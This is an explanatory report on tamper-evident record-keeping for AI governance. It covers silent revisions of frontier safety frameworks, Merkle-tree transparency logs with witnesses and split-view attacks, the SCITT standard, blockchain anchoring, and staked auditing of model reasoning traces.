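# Decentralised trust infrastructure for AI governance: design problems at scale and existing precedents

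## What is decentralised trust infrastructure, and which AI records would it hold?

Decentralised trust infrastructure is a system in which several independent parties keep and check records, so that no single party can forge, alter or withdraw one unnoticed. Web browsers already depend on a version of it, in which public logs list the certificates that identify websites and outsiders check those logs for fakes. In AI governance, it would hold the records that regulators, auditors, customers and researchers use to judge an AI company: its safety policy, test results, accident reports and logs of what its systems did. The company itself writes and stores most of these. Here, "record" means any stored statement of this kind, from a forty-page policy to a single line noting that an AI agent sent a payment.

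### How safety frameworks change

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, publish safety frameworks that state which dangerous abilities they will test for, what result would count as too dangerous, and what they would then do. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much of the change between versions of a framework a reader could learn from the company's own account of it.

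Zhu collected 43 public framework files from the twelve developers that published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Seven of the twelve had issued more than one labelled version. From these, Zhu took twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement that binds the company to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, force, disclosure or consequence. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the changelog or announcement would learn which commitment had changed and in what direction.

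Companies often announced changes only in part. Microsoft lengthened the interval between framework reviews from six months to twelve, and its changelog described this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Zhu coded the change as partially announced because the entry mentions the cadence but not that reviews would become less frequent. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling external research and government access to its models. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions the change, so Zhu coded it as silent.

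Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account from the developer. (The other four belong to xAI, which published none.) Those eight pairs contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate counts both groups as silent:

strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

Setting aside newly added commitments, Zhu found 306 material changes across all twelve pairs. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the figures are 33% and 30%, so the difference comes mainly from changes that were mentioned only vaguely. Zhu does not infer a motive for the changes.

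Developers replaced nine files with edited versions at the same web address or under the same version label, without giving them a new identifier. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname or a repaired hyperlink. The exception was a replacement dated March 2025, in which Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework so that it no longer covered models that merely matched the frontier. Meta also reworded the trigger for withholding a model from release. Both texts were labelled "version 1.1", so two people citing that version could disagree about what Meta had promised.

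A language model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first pass of coding behind these numbers, Zhu adjudicated, and no other human coded independently. The reliability checks also used Claude models, although Anthropic is one of the developers under study. On the announced, partial or silent question, two of those models agreed with the final codes at 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even tentative conclusions usually require at least 0.667. When Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate therefore looks much more robust, though it drops to 49% when counted by section of the document instead of by commitment. There is no comparable measurement for other regulated industries, so it is unknown whether 64% is high.

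### What a tamper-evident archive would have changed

If every version had gone, on the day of publication, into an archive that the developers could not edit and that its own keepers could not edit unnoticed, the nine swaps would have shown up at once as new text under an old label. The archive would also have preserved withdrawn documents. Anthropic publishes a changelog for four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its main policy, but the three earlier texts are no longer on the portal that hosted them, so readers cannot check the changes Anthropic reports. Without such an archive, Zhu had to recover fourteen files from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that happened to have copies.

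An archive would not have changed the 64% figure, because in those cases the company openly labelled and published the new version but described it incompletely. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored frameworks from the same group of twelve companies and concluded that without changelogs outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. An archive gives outsiders two authentic texts to compare, from which anyone can produce a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu traced one revision for which Anthropic had published its own redline. The redline marked all five material changes, but the accompanying prose accounts did not mention two of them on the strict count. A redline does not separate material edits from trivial ones, however, so somebody has to read it and do that. Zhu proposes a legal duty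 to list each changed commitment and the direction of the change, which an archive cannot supply.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Tamper evidence starts with the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Zhu hashed every file in the corpus. The hash of Meta's original version 1.1 begins with 9fa301d and that of its replacement with 8f88ef3, so anyone who had recorded the first hash would spot the swap without reading either document. They would still need the old file to learn what had changed.

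A hash alone does not identify a message's author, but a digital signature can. The signer has a secret private key and a linked public key that anyone may have. To sign a message m, the signer computes its hash H(m) and combines this with the private key to produce a signature s. Anyone who has m, s and the public key can run a check that fails if a single character of m has changed, or if a different private key produced s. A signature made with a stolen key still passes the check.

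The public key is only a long number, so people need to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given name, made by an organisation that has checked. An attestation is broader, covering any signed statement by a named party that something is true or that a requirement has been met, for example that a laboratory ran a certain test on a certain model and obtained a certain score. The party that signs a record is its issuer. The relying party is the person, firm or authority that acts on the record, such as a hospital buying an AI system or a regulator deciding whether to open an inquiry. A relying party also needs a list of issuers it can trust, so somebody has to decide which auditors belong on it.

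What the relying party gets from all this is authorship and integrity. A falsehood with a valid signature passes every one of these checks.

### How many parties must collude?

A useful measure of decentralisation is the number of parties that must collude or fail before a system accepts a false record. This is a better guide than a product's label, because people use "decentralised" loosely.

In a centralised arrangement, one party can change a record alone. A developer, for example, can change a framework it keeps on its own website. Moving the file to a regulator's database takes that power from the developer, which may be a large improvement, but a single corrupt official, or an intruder with the official's password, could still rewrite the entry.

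In a federated arrangement, several organisations each keep records for their own members and accept one another's records. For example, national authorities could each approve AI evaluators in their own country and recognise the approvals of all the others. A single careless or bribed authority is enough for a false approval to be accepted everywhere, and every new member adds another place where that could happen. But if one authority fails, the others keep running, and investigators know whose approvals to doubt.

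In this report, an arrangement is decentralised when a relying party accepts a record only after at least k of n independent keepers have signed it. With seven keepers and a threshold of five, a forger needs five keepers as accomplices, but three keepers going offline at once can hold up a genuine record. Raising k makes forgery harder and stoppages more likely. The keepers' independence matters as much as the threshold, because if four of the seven run on servers that one cloud company controls, that company needs only one other keeper to reach five.

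This count covers forgery and later tampering, but not whether the record was true when the issuer signed it. If a developer alone ran a test and reported the score, it could create a false record by itself, no matter how many parties store the record afterwards. Adding a second, independent tester would raise the number of parties needed to create a false record.

### The records in question

Six kinds of AI record are the main candidates. The table shows who usually issues each one and who has reason to check it.

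| Record | Usual issuer | Who would check it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Framework version | Developer | Regulators, auditors and researchers, by comparing it with earlier versions |
| Model identity | Developer | Evaluators and customers, by confirming that the model in service is the one that underwent testing |
| Evaluation result | Developer or outside evaluator | Regulators, buyers and rival evaluators, by repeating the test |
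| Incident report | Developer, or the organisation using the system | Regulators and injured parties, by comparing it with logs and other accounts |
| Agent action | Organisation running the agent | The other side of the transaction, and investigators after a loss |
| Computing use | Data-centre operator or chip owner | Regulators, or foreign governments under an agreement |

No single design will suit both frameworks and records of agent actions. A framework is already public and changes a few times a year, whereas agent actions may number in the billions and contain private data.

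Existing records of evaluation results are poor. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had ever reported a score. Some 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Model names were also inconsistent, with one model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Signing and archiving these results would establish who reported which number and when, but it would not supply the missing settings. A signed score is also of little use if the model's name is ambiguous, so model identity needs a record of its own.

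### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of any material modification, to publish the new text with a justification. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. In the EU, companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Signatories are expected to keep a changelog stating how and why their framework changed, and to send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires developers to list every changed commitment. Zhu found a strict silent rate of 60% in the three accounted pairs completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five completed after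 it, but these are too few pairs to show whether the law had an effect.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 has stricter checks. It requires a published framework with annual updates, transparency reports before the release of new or modified frontier models, and a yearly audit by an independent third party, with rules on keeping and publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the campaign group Transparency Coalition. The audit requirement starts in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

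The EU AI Act also requires logs from running systems if they are "high-risk", a class that includes AI used in areas such as hiring and biometric identification (Annex III) and AI in regulated products (Annex I). Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Remote biometric identification systems must log, at a minimum, the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months and their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Organisations that deploy the systems have the same six-month minimum for logs, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's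 *Article 26*.

None of this is binding yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. One reason was that technical standards were late. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists one standard, on quality management, as finished and the rest as still in development.

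The logging articles do not require providers to sign or hash the logs, or to deposit anything with an outside party. The minimum retention period is six months, but the Omnibus gives the AI Office five years from an infringement to impose penalties for the systems it supervises directly. A provider whose system did not justify a longer retention period could lawfully delete its logs after six months, even though the Office might want them for another four and a half years. A hash stored elsewhere would survive the deletion, but nobody could reconstruct the log from it.

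## How can a log show that nobody has rewritten it?

A hash noted in advance will expose a swapped file, such as Meta's version 1.1, but it protects only that one file. The keeper of an archive with thousands of records could also delete one, insert one with a false date, or change the order. A transparency log is a list of records built so that outsiders can detect all of these changes. The organisation that runs it, called the log operator, is supposed only to add records at the end. The operator can still edit its own disks, but anyone who kept a few dozen bytes from before the edit can detect it.

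### From a chain to a tree

The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each link is a hash of the newest record together with the previous link. Take eight records, r1 to r8, and write H for the hash function and || for joining two pieces of data end to end:

c1 = H(r1)

c2 = H(c1 || r2)

and so on, up to c8 = H(c7 || r8)

Suppose r3 is an outside laboratory's report on whether a model gives dangerous help with biology. If the operator changes one digit of the report, c3 changes, and because c4 is computed from c3, every later link changes too. A regulator who had noted c8, which is 32 bytes long with SHA-256, would find that recomputing the chain from the altered records gives a different value. The operator could rebuild the whole chain around the altered report in moments, so the regulator can detect the change only by having kept a copy of the original c8.

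Chains are slow to check, though. To confirm that r3 belongs to the chain ending in c8, a hospital needs c2 and all five later records. In a log of a billion records, it would have to download almost all of them to check the third.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define one for the public logs of website certificates in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. The operator hashes each record, then hashes neighbouring results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains.

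```
                       R8
              /                  \
          h1234                  h5678
         /      \               /      \
      h12        h34         h56        h78
     /   \      /   \       /   \      /   \
    h1   h2    h3   h4     h5   h6    h7   h8
```

Here h3 = H(0 || r3), h34 = H(1 || h3 || h4), and the root R8 = H(1 || h1234 || h5678). The leading byte is 0 for a record and 1 for a pair, which stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. When the number of records is not a power of two, the left branch holds the largest power of two below that number. A log of six therefore has records one to four on the left, and five and six on the right.

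### Proving that the third record is in the log

Suppose the hospital has the laboratory's report, r3, and the root, R8. The operator sends it three more hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. These are the siblings of the hashes on the path from r3 up to the root, and together they form an inclusion proof. The hospital then works upwards:

h3 = H(0 || r3)

h34 = H(1 || h3 || h4)

h1234 = H(1 || h12 || h34)

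R8 = H(1 || h1234 || h5678)

If the final hash matches the root the hospital already had, the log contains the report exactly as the hospital holds it. The proof consists of three 32-byte hashes, 96 bytes in total, and the hospital doesn't need to see the other seven records. To fake a proof for an altered report, the operator would have to break SHA-256.

Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so the length of a proof grows with the logarithm of the log:

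number of hashes ≤ log2(n), rounded up

A proof for a log of a million records needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. For a log of 2^30 records (about a billion), it needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, because each doubling of the log adds one hash.

Programmers already rely on these proofs without noticing them. Google runs a log that records the name, version and hash of published packages for the Go programming language. Go's standard download tool checks an inclusion proof for every package it fetches (Valsorda, 2025, *Building a Transparent Keyserver*).

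### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows that one record is in the log under one root. The operator could still have removed other records. To check for that, an outsider needs to compare an old root with a new one.

Suppose an auditor noted the root R6 when the log had six records, and it now has eight. The operator sends three hashes, h1234, h56 and h78, which form a consistency proof. The auditor uses them for two calculations:

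H(1 || h1234 || h56) must equal the old root, R6

H(1 || h1234 || H(1 || h56 || h78)) must equal the new root, R8

The hashes h1234 and h56 cover the first six records, and both calculations use them. If both give the correct result, the old and new logs begin with the same six records in the same order. If the operator had altered the third record in between, no value of h1234 could make both calculations correct. Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof needs at most one hash more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of records, rounded up. For a billion records, the limit is 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

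### Checkpoints and receipts

The auditor also needs to show that R6 came from the operator, who could otherwise deny it. Operators therefore publish signed checkpoints, each containing the log's name, the number of records in it and the root hash. If an operator signs two checkpoints that give different roots for the same log at eight records, anyone who holds both can prove the misconduct to a third party using only the operator's public key.

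A receipt combines an inclusion proof with the operator's signature, so that the holder of a record can keep the evidence with it. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, sets out a standard format containing the size of the log, the position of the record, the sibling hashes and a signature over the root. It recommends leaving out the root, so that the person checking the receipt has to calculate it from the record and the sibling hashes before checking the signature. This guards against software that confirms a signature without checking that it belongs to the right tree.

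A hospital could check a receipt offline years later, even if the operator had gone out of business, as long as the hospital still had the operator's public key. Receipts leak some information, though. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that holds only notices of data breaches, where each new receipt would reveal how many notices came before it. A log of AI incident reports kept for a single developer would have the same problem.

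### The split view

An operator can also show different trees to different people. For example, a developer might run its own log, in which the eighth record is the result of a safeguards test. It could give the regulator a tree in which the model failed and give customers one in which it passed. The first seven records would be identical, and both trees would have a properly signed checkpoint, give working inclusion proofs, and be consistent with the old root R6. This is called a split view, and neither the regulator nor the customers could detect it alone.

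Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not close this gap, so "it is necessary to treat each log as a trusted third party". That would be a poor result for an AI developer's own log, since the aim was to avoid trusting the developer.

One remedy is for readers to exchange checkpoints. If the regulator and one customer compare theirs, they will find two different roots for a log of eight records, both signed by the operator. If the checkpoints cover different numbers of records, the readers can ask the operator for a consistency proof between them, which it will be unable to produce. A single comparison is enough to expose the fraud, but most customers have no contact with the regulator or with one another, and whoever controls a customer's network connection can block the exchange. Readers may also be reluctant to reveal which logs they consult.

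The other remedy is to have independent parties make the comparison in advance. A witness countersigns a checkpoint after confirming that the log has only grown since the last one it signed. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification that several public witnesses follow, sets out the procedure:

1. The operator sends its new checkpoint, the size of the log when the witness last signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
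2. The witness checks the operator's signature and compares the old size with its own notes.
3. It verifies the consistency proof. If the proof fails, it refuses to sign, and it may keep the request as evidence.
4. It saves the new checkpoint, and only then returns a dated signature, known as a cosignature.

The witness has to compare and save in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two requests arrived together, the older could overwrite the newer, and the witness's saved state would no longer cover the latest records.

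Witnessing takes few resources because a witness keeps only one checkpoint per log and never reads the records. Valsorda added a witnessed log to a small service for looking up people's encryption keys. The change, including privacy protections, took fewer than 500 lines of code, and collecting the cosignatures delayed each new checkpoint by less than a second.

### How many dishonest witnesses does a split view need?

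Suppose there are n witnesses and readers accept a checkpoint only if at least k of them have signed it. To create a split view, the operator needs k signatures on one version and k on the other, which makes 2k signatures in total. If s witnesses sign both versions, the number of different witnesses involved is 2k − s. This cannot be more than n, so:

s ≥ 2k − n

An honest witness will not sign both versions, because it would need a consistency proof between them and none exists. The s witnesses who signed both must therefore be dishonest or have lost control of their keys. With ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, s is at least 2 × 7 − 10 = 4.

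Four dishonest witnesses are also enough. They sign both versions, and the operator shows one version to three of the honest witnesses and the other to the remaining three, so each version gets seven signatures.

| Signatures required out of ten | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 |
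| 10 | 10 | 0 |

With a threshold of five, the operator can deceive everyone without accomplices by showing each half of the witnesses a different version of the log. A threshold must be more than half the number of witnesses to give any protection.

If a checkpoint needs signatures from five of seven witnesses, a forger needs five accomplices among them. Creating a split view, in which different readers see different versions of the log, takes only 2 × 5 − 7 = 3 accomplices, because the honest witnesses sign in good faith whichever version they receive.

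The calculation assumes that everybody applies the same threshold, but thresholds can differ. Monitors, which check a log for false or suspicious entries, can wait longer for signatures than customers can, so they can require more. Valsorda gives an example in which customers accept 3 signatures out of 10 and monitors should therefore insist on 8. The minimum overlap is then 3 + 8 − 10 = 1, so one dishonest witness could still let the operator show customers and monitors different logs. Even if monitors insisted on all 10 signatures, three dishonest witnesses would be enough, so stricter monitors can only partly make up for a low customer threshold.

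An operator could also give monitors a genuine but month-old checkpoint, hiding all the records added since. Valsorda's first version had this flaw, and the fix was to check the dates on the cosignatures. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* does not yet specify how monitors should obtain the larger set of signatures they need.

### Witnesses in operation

Public witnesses exist, but many are still trial services. The Witness Network, a shared project, publishes lists of logs that participating witnesses load automatically, so a new log does not have to negotiate with each witness. Valsorda's service uses three of these witnesses and requires signatures from two.

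In November 2026, IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page listed a testing witness and a staging witness, the second for trials before full service. IPng had tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. Its production witness, which others are meant to rely on, was under construction with no launch date. In April 2026, Google was running development and staging witnesses and preparing a production witness. Valsorda's company, Geomys, runs a staging witness on a best-effort basis, with no one on call if it fails. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users that the witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs".

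Sigsum, an open-source project for logging software signatures, is further along. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes its first production policy, a published list of the logs and witnesses that users' software should accept. The policy lists two logs and three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. The three companies share a parent company, which Rudberg names as a weakness. If the parent could instruct all three to sign, they would count as one witness in the quorum calculation.

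An earlier Google project placed 15 purpose-built witness devices with custodians around the world. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* treats them as a single "reputational unit" because one Google team operates them all. Spreading out the devices protects against a fire or seizure in one place and makes the team harder to coerce, but it still puts only one organisation's reputation at stake.

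Computing capacity is therefore unlikely to limit witnessing for AI records. If every frontier developer ran a hundred logs, one witness of the kind IPng tested could follow all of them. Independent organisations that will commit to running a reliable witness for years are much scarcer. On this evidence, a regulator that wanted ten independent production witnesses would have to recruit most of them itself.

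### One evaluation report, step by step

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common design that covers who may add a record, what information must accompany it, and how an auditor can check that the operator followed its own rules. Trees and witnesses do not settle these matters. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published the document in June 2026 as RFC 9943. The design is also called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. It was written for software suppliers, who issue statements such as component lists and security scan results, but the format does not depend on the subject.

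Suppose a laboratory has finished a sixty-page report on a developer's new model and wants the hospital, the regulator and everyone else to be able to check the report later.

**Signing.** The laboratory wraps the report in an envelope that names the laboratory as issuer and the model as subject, then signs the report and this information together to produce a signed statement. If the report is too long or too sensitive to send out, the laboratory can sign and submit a hash of it instead. The subject needs an exact identifier because readers will use it to find every other statement about the same model.

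**Registration.** The laboratory sends the signed statement to a transparency service, which is a log operator that also applies entry rules. The service must verify the signature and confirm that the laboratory's key traces back to an authority on its accepted list. It then applies its registration policy, which sets any further conditions. RFC 9943 lets each service decide what those conditions are. A service for AI evaluations might, for example, admit only accredited laboratories and reject any statement without a model identifier.

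The service must register the policy and the list of authorities in its own log, and must apply the latest registered version of each. It can change either at any time, but each change is logged like any other record. A service that quietly dropped its accreditation requirement would leave a dated entry showing the new rule.

The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The sample receipt in RFC 9943 comes from a log of eight entries and contains three sibling hashes, like the example above. Anyone can attach the receipt to the signed statement to form a transparent statement. The laboratory can also register the same report with a second service and attach both receipts, so that readers who distrust one service can rely on the other.

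The developer's sales team sends the hospital the report with its receipt. The hospital's software hashes the statement, calculates the root and checks the service's signature without contacting the service. The standard allows the hospital to stop there and trust the service to have verified the laboratory's signature. A more careful hospital would also check that signature itself, so that a dishonest service could not deceive it on its own.

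An auditor with access to the log can replay it from the beginning. The service must provide enough information for the auditor to repeat each registration check under the policy in force at the time. The auditor can then find out whether the service admitted a laboratory that did not qualify, or broke its own rules in some other way.

Some months later, the laboratory discovers that it had misconfigured part of the test. It cannot delete the report from the log, so it registers a corrected one with the same issuer and subject. The original report's receipt remains valid, so a developer that preferred the first score could keep handing out that report, and the hospital's check would still succeed. To find the correction, the hospital would have to search the log for later statements about the same model. Valsorda describes the same limitation in the key lookup service, where an inclusion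 proof confirms that a key is in the log but not that it is that person's latest.

The order of entries can also mislead. Birkholz and colleagues warn that statements may not enter the log in the order their issuers signed them. If the laboratory finishes its report in March and registers it in June, the log gives evidence that the report existed in June, but it cannot show whether the developer had the result before releasing the model in April.

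RFC 9943 also requires a service to show everyone the same log, but it leaves open how. It mentions protected hardware, agreement among several machines and cryptographic evidence as possible means. Two services could follow the standard and give quite different protection against a split view, so the hospital needs to know which method the service that issued its receipt uses. Mih (2026), in a draft proposal to the same standards body, describes one way to add witnesses. A log's operator registers its checkpoints as signed statements with a transparency service run by someone else, and that service acts as a witness.

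### A false report gets the same receipt

Suppose the laboratory never ran a third of the test questions and reported a failure rate of 4% when the true figure was 40%. Its signature is still valid. The transparency service accepts the statement because the laboratory is on its list and the envelope has the required fields. The witnesses cosign the next checkpoint without seeing the report, since they check only how the log has grown. The hospital's software then finds no problem. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer".

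The laboratory can no longer deny the report or quietly replace it. If a rival later measures 40%, the 4% figure is still in the log with the laboratory's signature on it, and a regulator can use it as evidence. An organisation that depends on its reputation has good reason to be careful about what it signs. But this deterrent works only if somebody eventually recognises that the entry is false.

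Spotting a false entry is fairly easy with website certificates. The owner of a website knows which certificates it ordered, so it can search the logs for its own name and find any it did not order. Users of Valsorda's service can likewise look for unfamiliar keys beside their own email address. Nobody can spot a false evaluation score just by reading it, so a monitor would have to repeat the test. That requires access to the same model and to the settings the laboratory used, and published results usually omit some of those settings. A registration policy could exclude reports that omit them, but the developer would still decide whether to give access to the model, unless a contract or a law required it.

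## Is a blockchain needed, or would a regulator's database do?

Witnesses can stop a log operator from rewriting its log unnoticed, but the operator still decides what goes in. If a laboratory submits a damaging report on a model and the operator never adds it, the witnesses have nothing to compare and the laboratory has no receipt. A blockchain is one solution. It is a shared ledger, built as a chain of hashed batches called blocks, and several operators must agree on its entries.

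### Five places to keep a report

If the laboratory has signed its report, whoever stores it cannot change the text without invalidating the signature, but could still refuse the report, backdate its entry, withhold it or delete it.

A regulator could keep the report in its own database, or accredited auditors could each keep an archive for their own clients. The report could also be held in a witnessed log, on a permissioned ledger run jointly by a fixed group of admitted operators, or on a public blockchain such as Ethereum, where anyone can become an operator by putting money at risk. The table assumes that the log has ten witnesses with a threshold of seven, and that five of the permissioned ledger's seven operators must agree.

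| Arrangement | Who can falsify the history | Who can delete an entry | Who can delay or refuse one | Main cost | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's database | Staff, or an intruder with their access | The same people | The regulator | Servers and staff | The regulator, in court and before parliament |
| Auditors' archive | The auditor holding the file | The same auditor | That auditor, though the laboratory can try another | Audit fees and a system at each firm | The auditor, under its contract and accreditation |
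| Witnessed log | The operator with four dishonest witnesses | The operator, but not unnoticed | The operator | One operator and ten light witnesses | The operator |
| Permissioned ledger | Three operators together | All seven, by destroying their copies | Three operators together | Seven full operators and a joint rulebook | The members, if their contract says so |
| Public blockchain | Whoever controls enough stake or computing power | In practice nobody, because so many machines hold copies | One operator can delay; a controlling group can refuse | A fee for every entry | Nobody in particular |

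The regulator's database is the weakest option against tampering but the strongest on legal recourse (last column). A laboratory whose report goes missing from the database can complain or sue, whereas on a public blockchain it would struggle to find anyone to sue. The law offers even less recourse if AI agents do the checking. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found in *AI Identity* that no jurisdiction has set up a liability framework for autonomous agents.

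Agreeing on joint rules for a blockchain may take more work than running the computers. Australian Government Architecture, which guides Australian agencies on technology, says the biggest challenge in deploying a blockchain is aligning datasets with separate histories. It also warns that centralised governance may cancel the benefits.

### What consensus adds to a log

Consensus is the procedure by which a ledger's operators settle on the next entry even though some of them may have crashed or may be lying. Engineers call such arbitrary failures Byzantine faults. Suppose there are n operators, of whom at most f are faulty. The others cannot wait for all n votes, because the faulty ones may never reply and nobody can tell a dead operator from a slow one. They have to act on n − f votes. By the overlap rule used for witnesses, any two groups of that size share at least this many members:

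2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

An honest operator will not vote for two different entries in the same position. The ledger is therefore safe if the overlap always includes an honest operator, which requires n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or:

n ≥ 3f + 1

With six operators, two of them dishonest, four votes must be enough to settle an entry. The dishonest pair can vote with two honest operators to record the laboratory's report as entry eight, and with the other two to record something else as entry eight. With seven operators, five votes settle an entry, and any two groups of five share at least three members. Only two operators are dishonest, so at least one of the three is honest and will not vote for both versions.

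Witnesses can only sign or decline what a log operator sends them, whereas in many consensus systems the operators take turns proposing the next batch of entries. If the laboratory sends its report to all seven operators, one that leaves it out only delays it until another's turn. A batch needs five votes, so it takes three operators to block the report permanently, by refusing to vote for any batch that contains it. Three operators can also halt the whole ledger by going offline.

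But most AI records do not need a single agreed order. Order matters when two records conflict and the earlier one wins, as when someone spends the same coin twice or two data centres claim the same computing allowance under an agreement. Two laboratories' reports on the same model can both be valid, whichever came first. A laboratory worried that a log will refuse its report can also send it to several independent logs. Only one needs to accept it, which is much easier to achieve than a five-vote majority.

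### Anchoring a log to a public blockchain

A log can get some of a public blockchain's protection without storing its records on it. The operator posts only the log's checkpoint to the chain, perhaps once an hour, which is called anchoring. Readers can then compare the root hash in a receipt with one that everybody else can see. An operator that posted two different roots for a log of the same size would leave permanent public evidence against itself.

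Anchoring periodic checkpoints on a public chain costs far less than posting every agent action. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the price of adding one short record, a rating of an AI agent, to three public chains. The median was $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base, a cheaper chain that settles on Ethereum. If a checkpoint cost the same, anchoring one every hour would cost about $480 a year on Ethereum and $24 on Base. Posting a billion agent actions individually would cost $55 million on Ethereum or $2.7 million on Base, before any rise in fees from the extra traffic.

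A plain anchor does not replace a witness, because the chain stores whatever root the operator sends. Somebody still has to request a consistency proof between each anchor and the next. Records added since the last anchor are not protected until the next one.

### Paying strangers to audit

Some designers also want to use blockchains to catch reports that were false from the start, by paying independent strangers to check the content and fining those who check badly. An early example is *SAKSHI* (Bhat, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a proposed market for AI services. It handles billing and disputes on the chain and sends queries and answers outside it. Challengers who have deposited money test whether each supplier is running the agreed model.

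*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer. A second paper, also called *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), extends the design and gives a medical example of why the working matters. Two models correctly calculate a patient's stroke-risk score as 2, but one of them inferred high blood pressure from a kidney test instead of reading it in the notes, so it would go wrong on a patient with a normal kidney test.

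TRUST splits a trace into segments and links them in a graph with five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations. Programs check the arithmetic, language models check ordinary steps, and human experts make the difficult judgements. Anyone can apply to be an auditor by depositing tokens, known as a stake. A lottery weighted by stake picks a panel for each segment. Each auditor publishes a hash of its vote combined with a random number, and reveals the vote only after the others have published their hashes, so that nobody can copy another auditor's vote. A segment passes if auditors with at least 66% of the panel's stake approve it.

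Auditors get decryption keys only for their own segments and the steps directly above them, which is meant to stop anyone from reassembling a developer's full trace. The chain stores the votes, the verdicts and a Merkle root, while the encrypted text is stored elsewhere.

An auditor that votes with the consensus earns a reward. One that votes against it may lose part of its stake, with a probability that rises as its reputation falls. In the papers' example, the reward is 6, the penalty is 8, the highest chance of a penalty is 0.5, and honest humans are wrong 30% of the time. The expected earnings per segment are:

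honest auditor: 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0

malicious auditor: −0.5 × 8 = −4.0

The main theorem uses this result to derive long-run bounds. Over a day of 1,440 segments, the chance that an honest auditor fails to make a profit is below 10^−80, and the chance that a malicious one breaks even is below 10^−27.

In experiments on 200 annotated traces, TRUST judged 72.4% correctly, against 68.7% for a simple majority vote of language models and 67.7% for the best single model. When Huang and colleagues flipped 20% of the votes to simulate corrupt auditors, the scores fell to 63.4% for TRUST and 61.4% for the majority vote. TRUST's lead over the majority vote therefore shrank from 3.7 points to 2.0, although they write that it widens as corruption grows.

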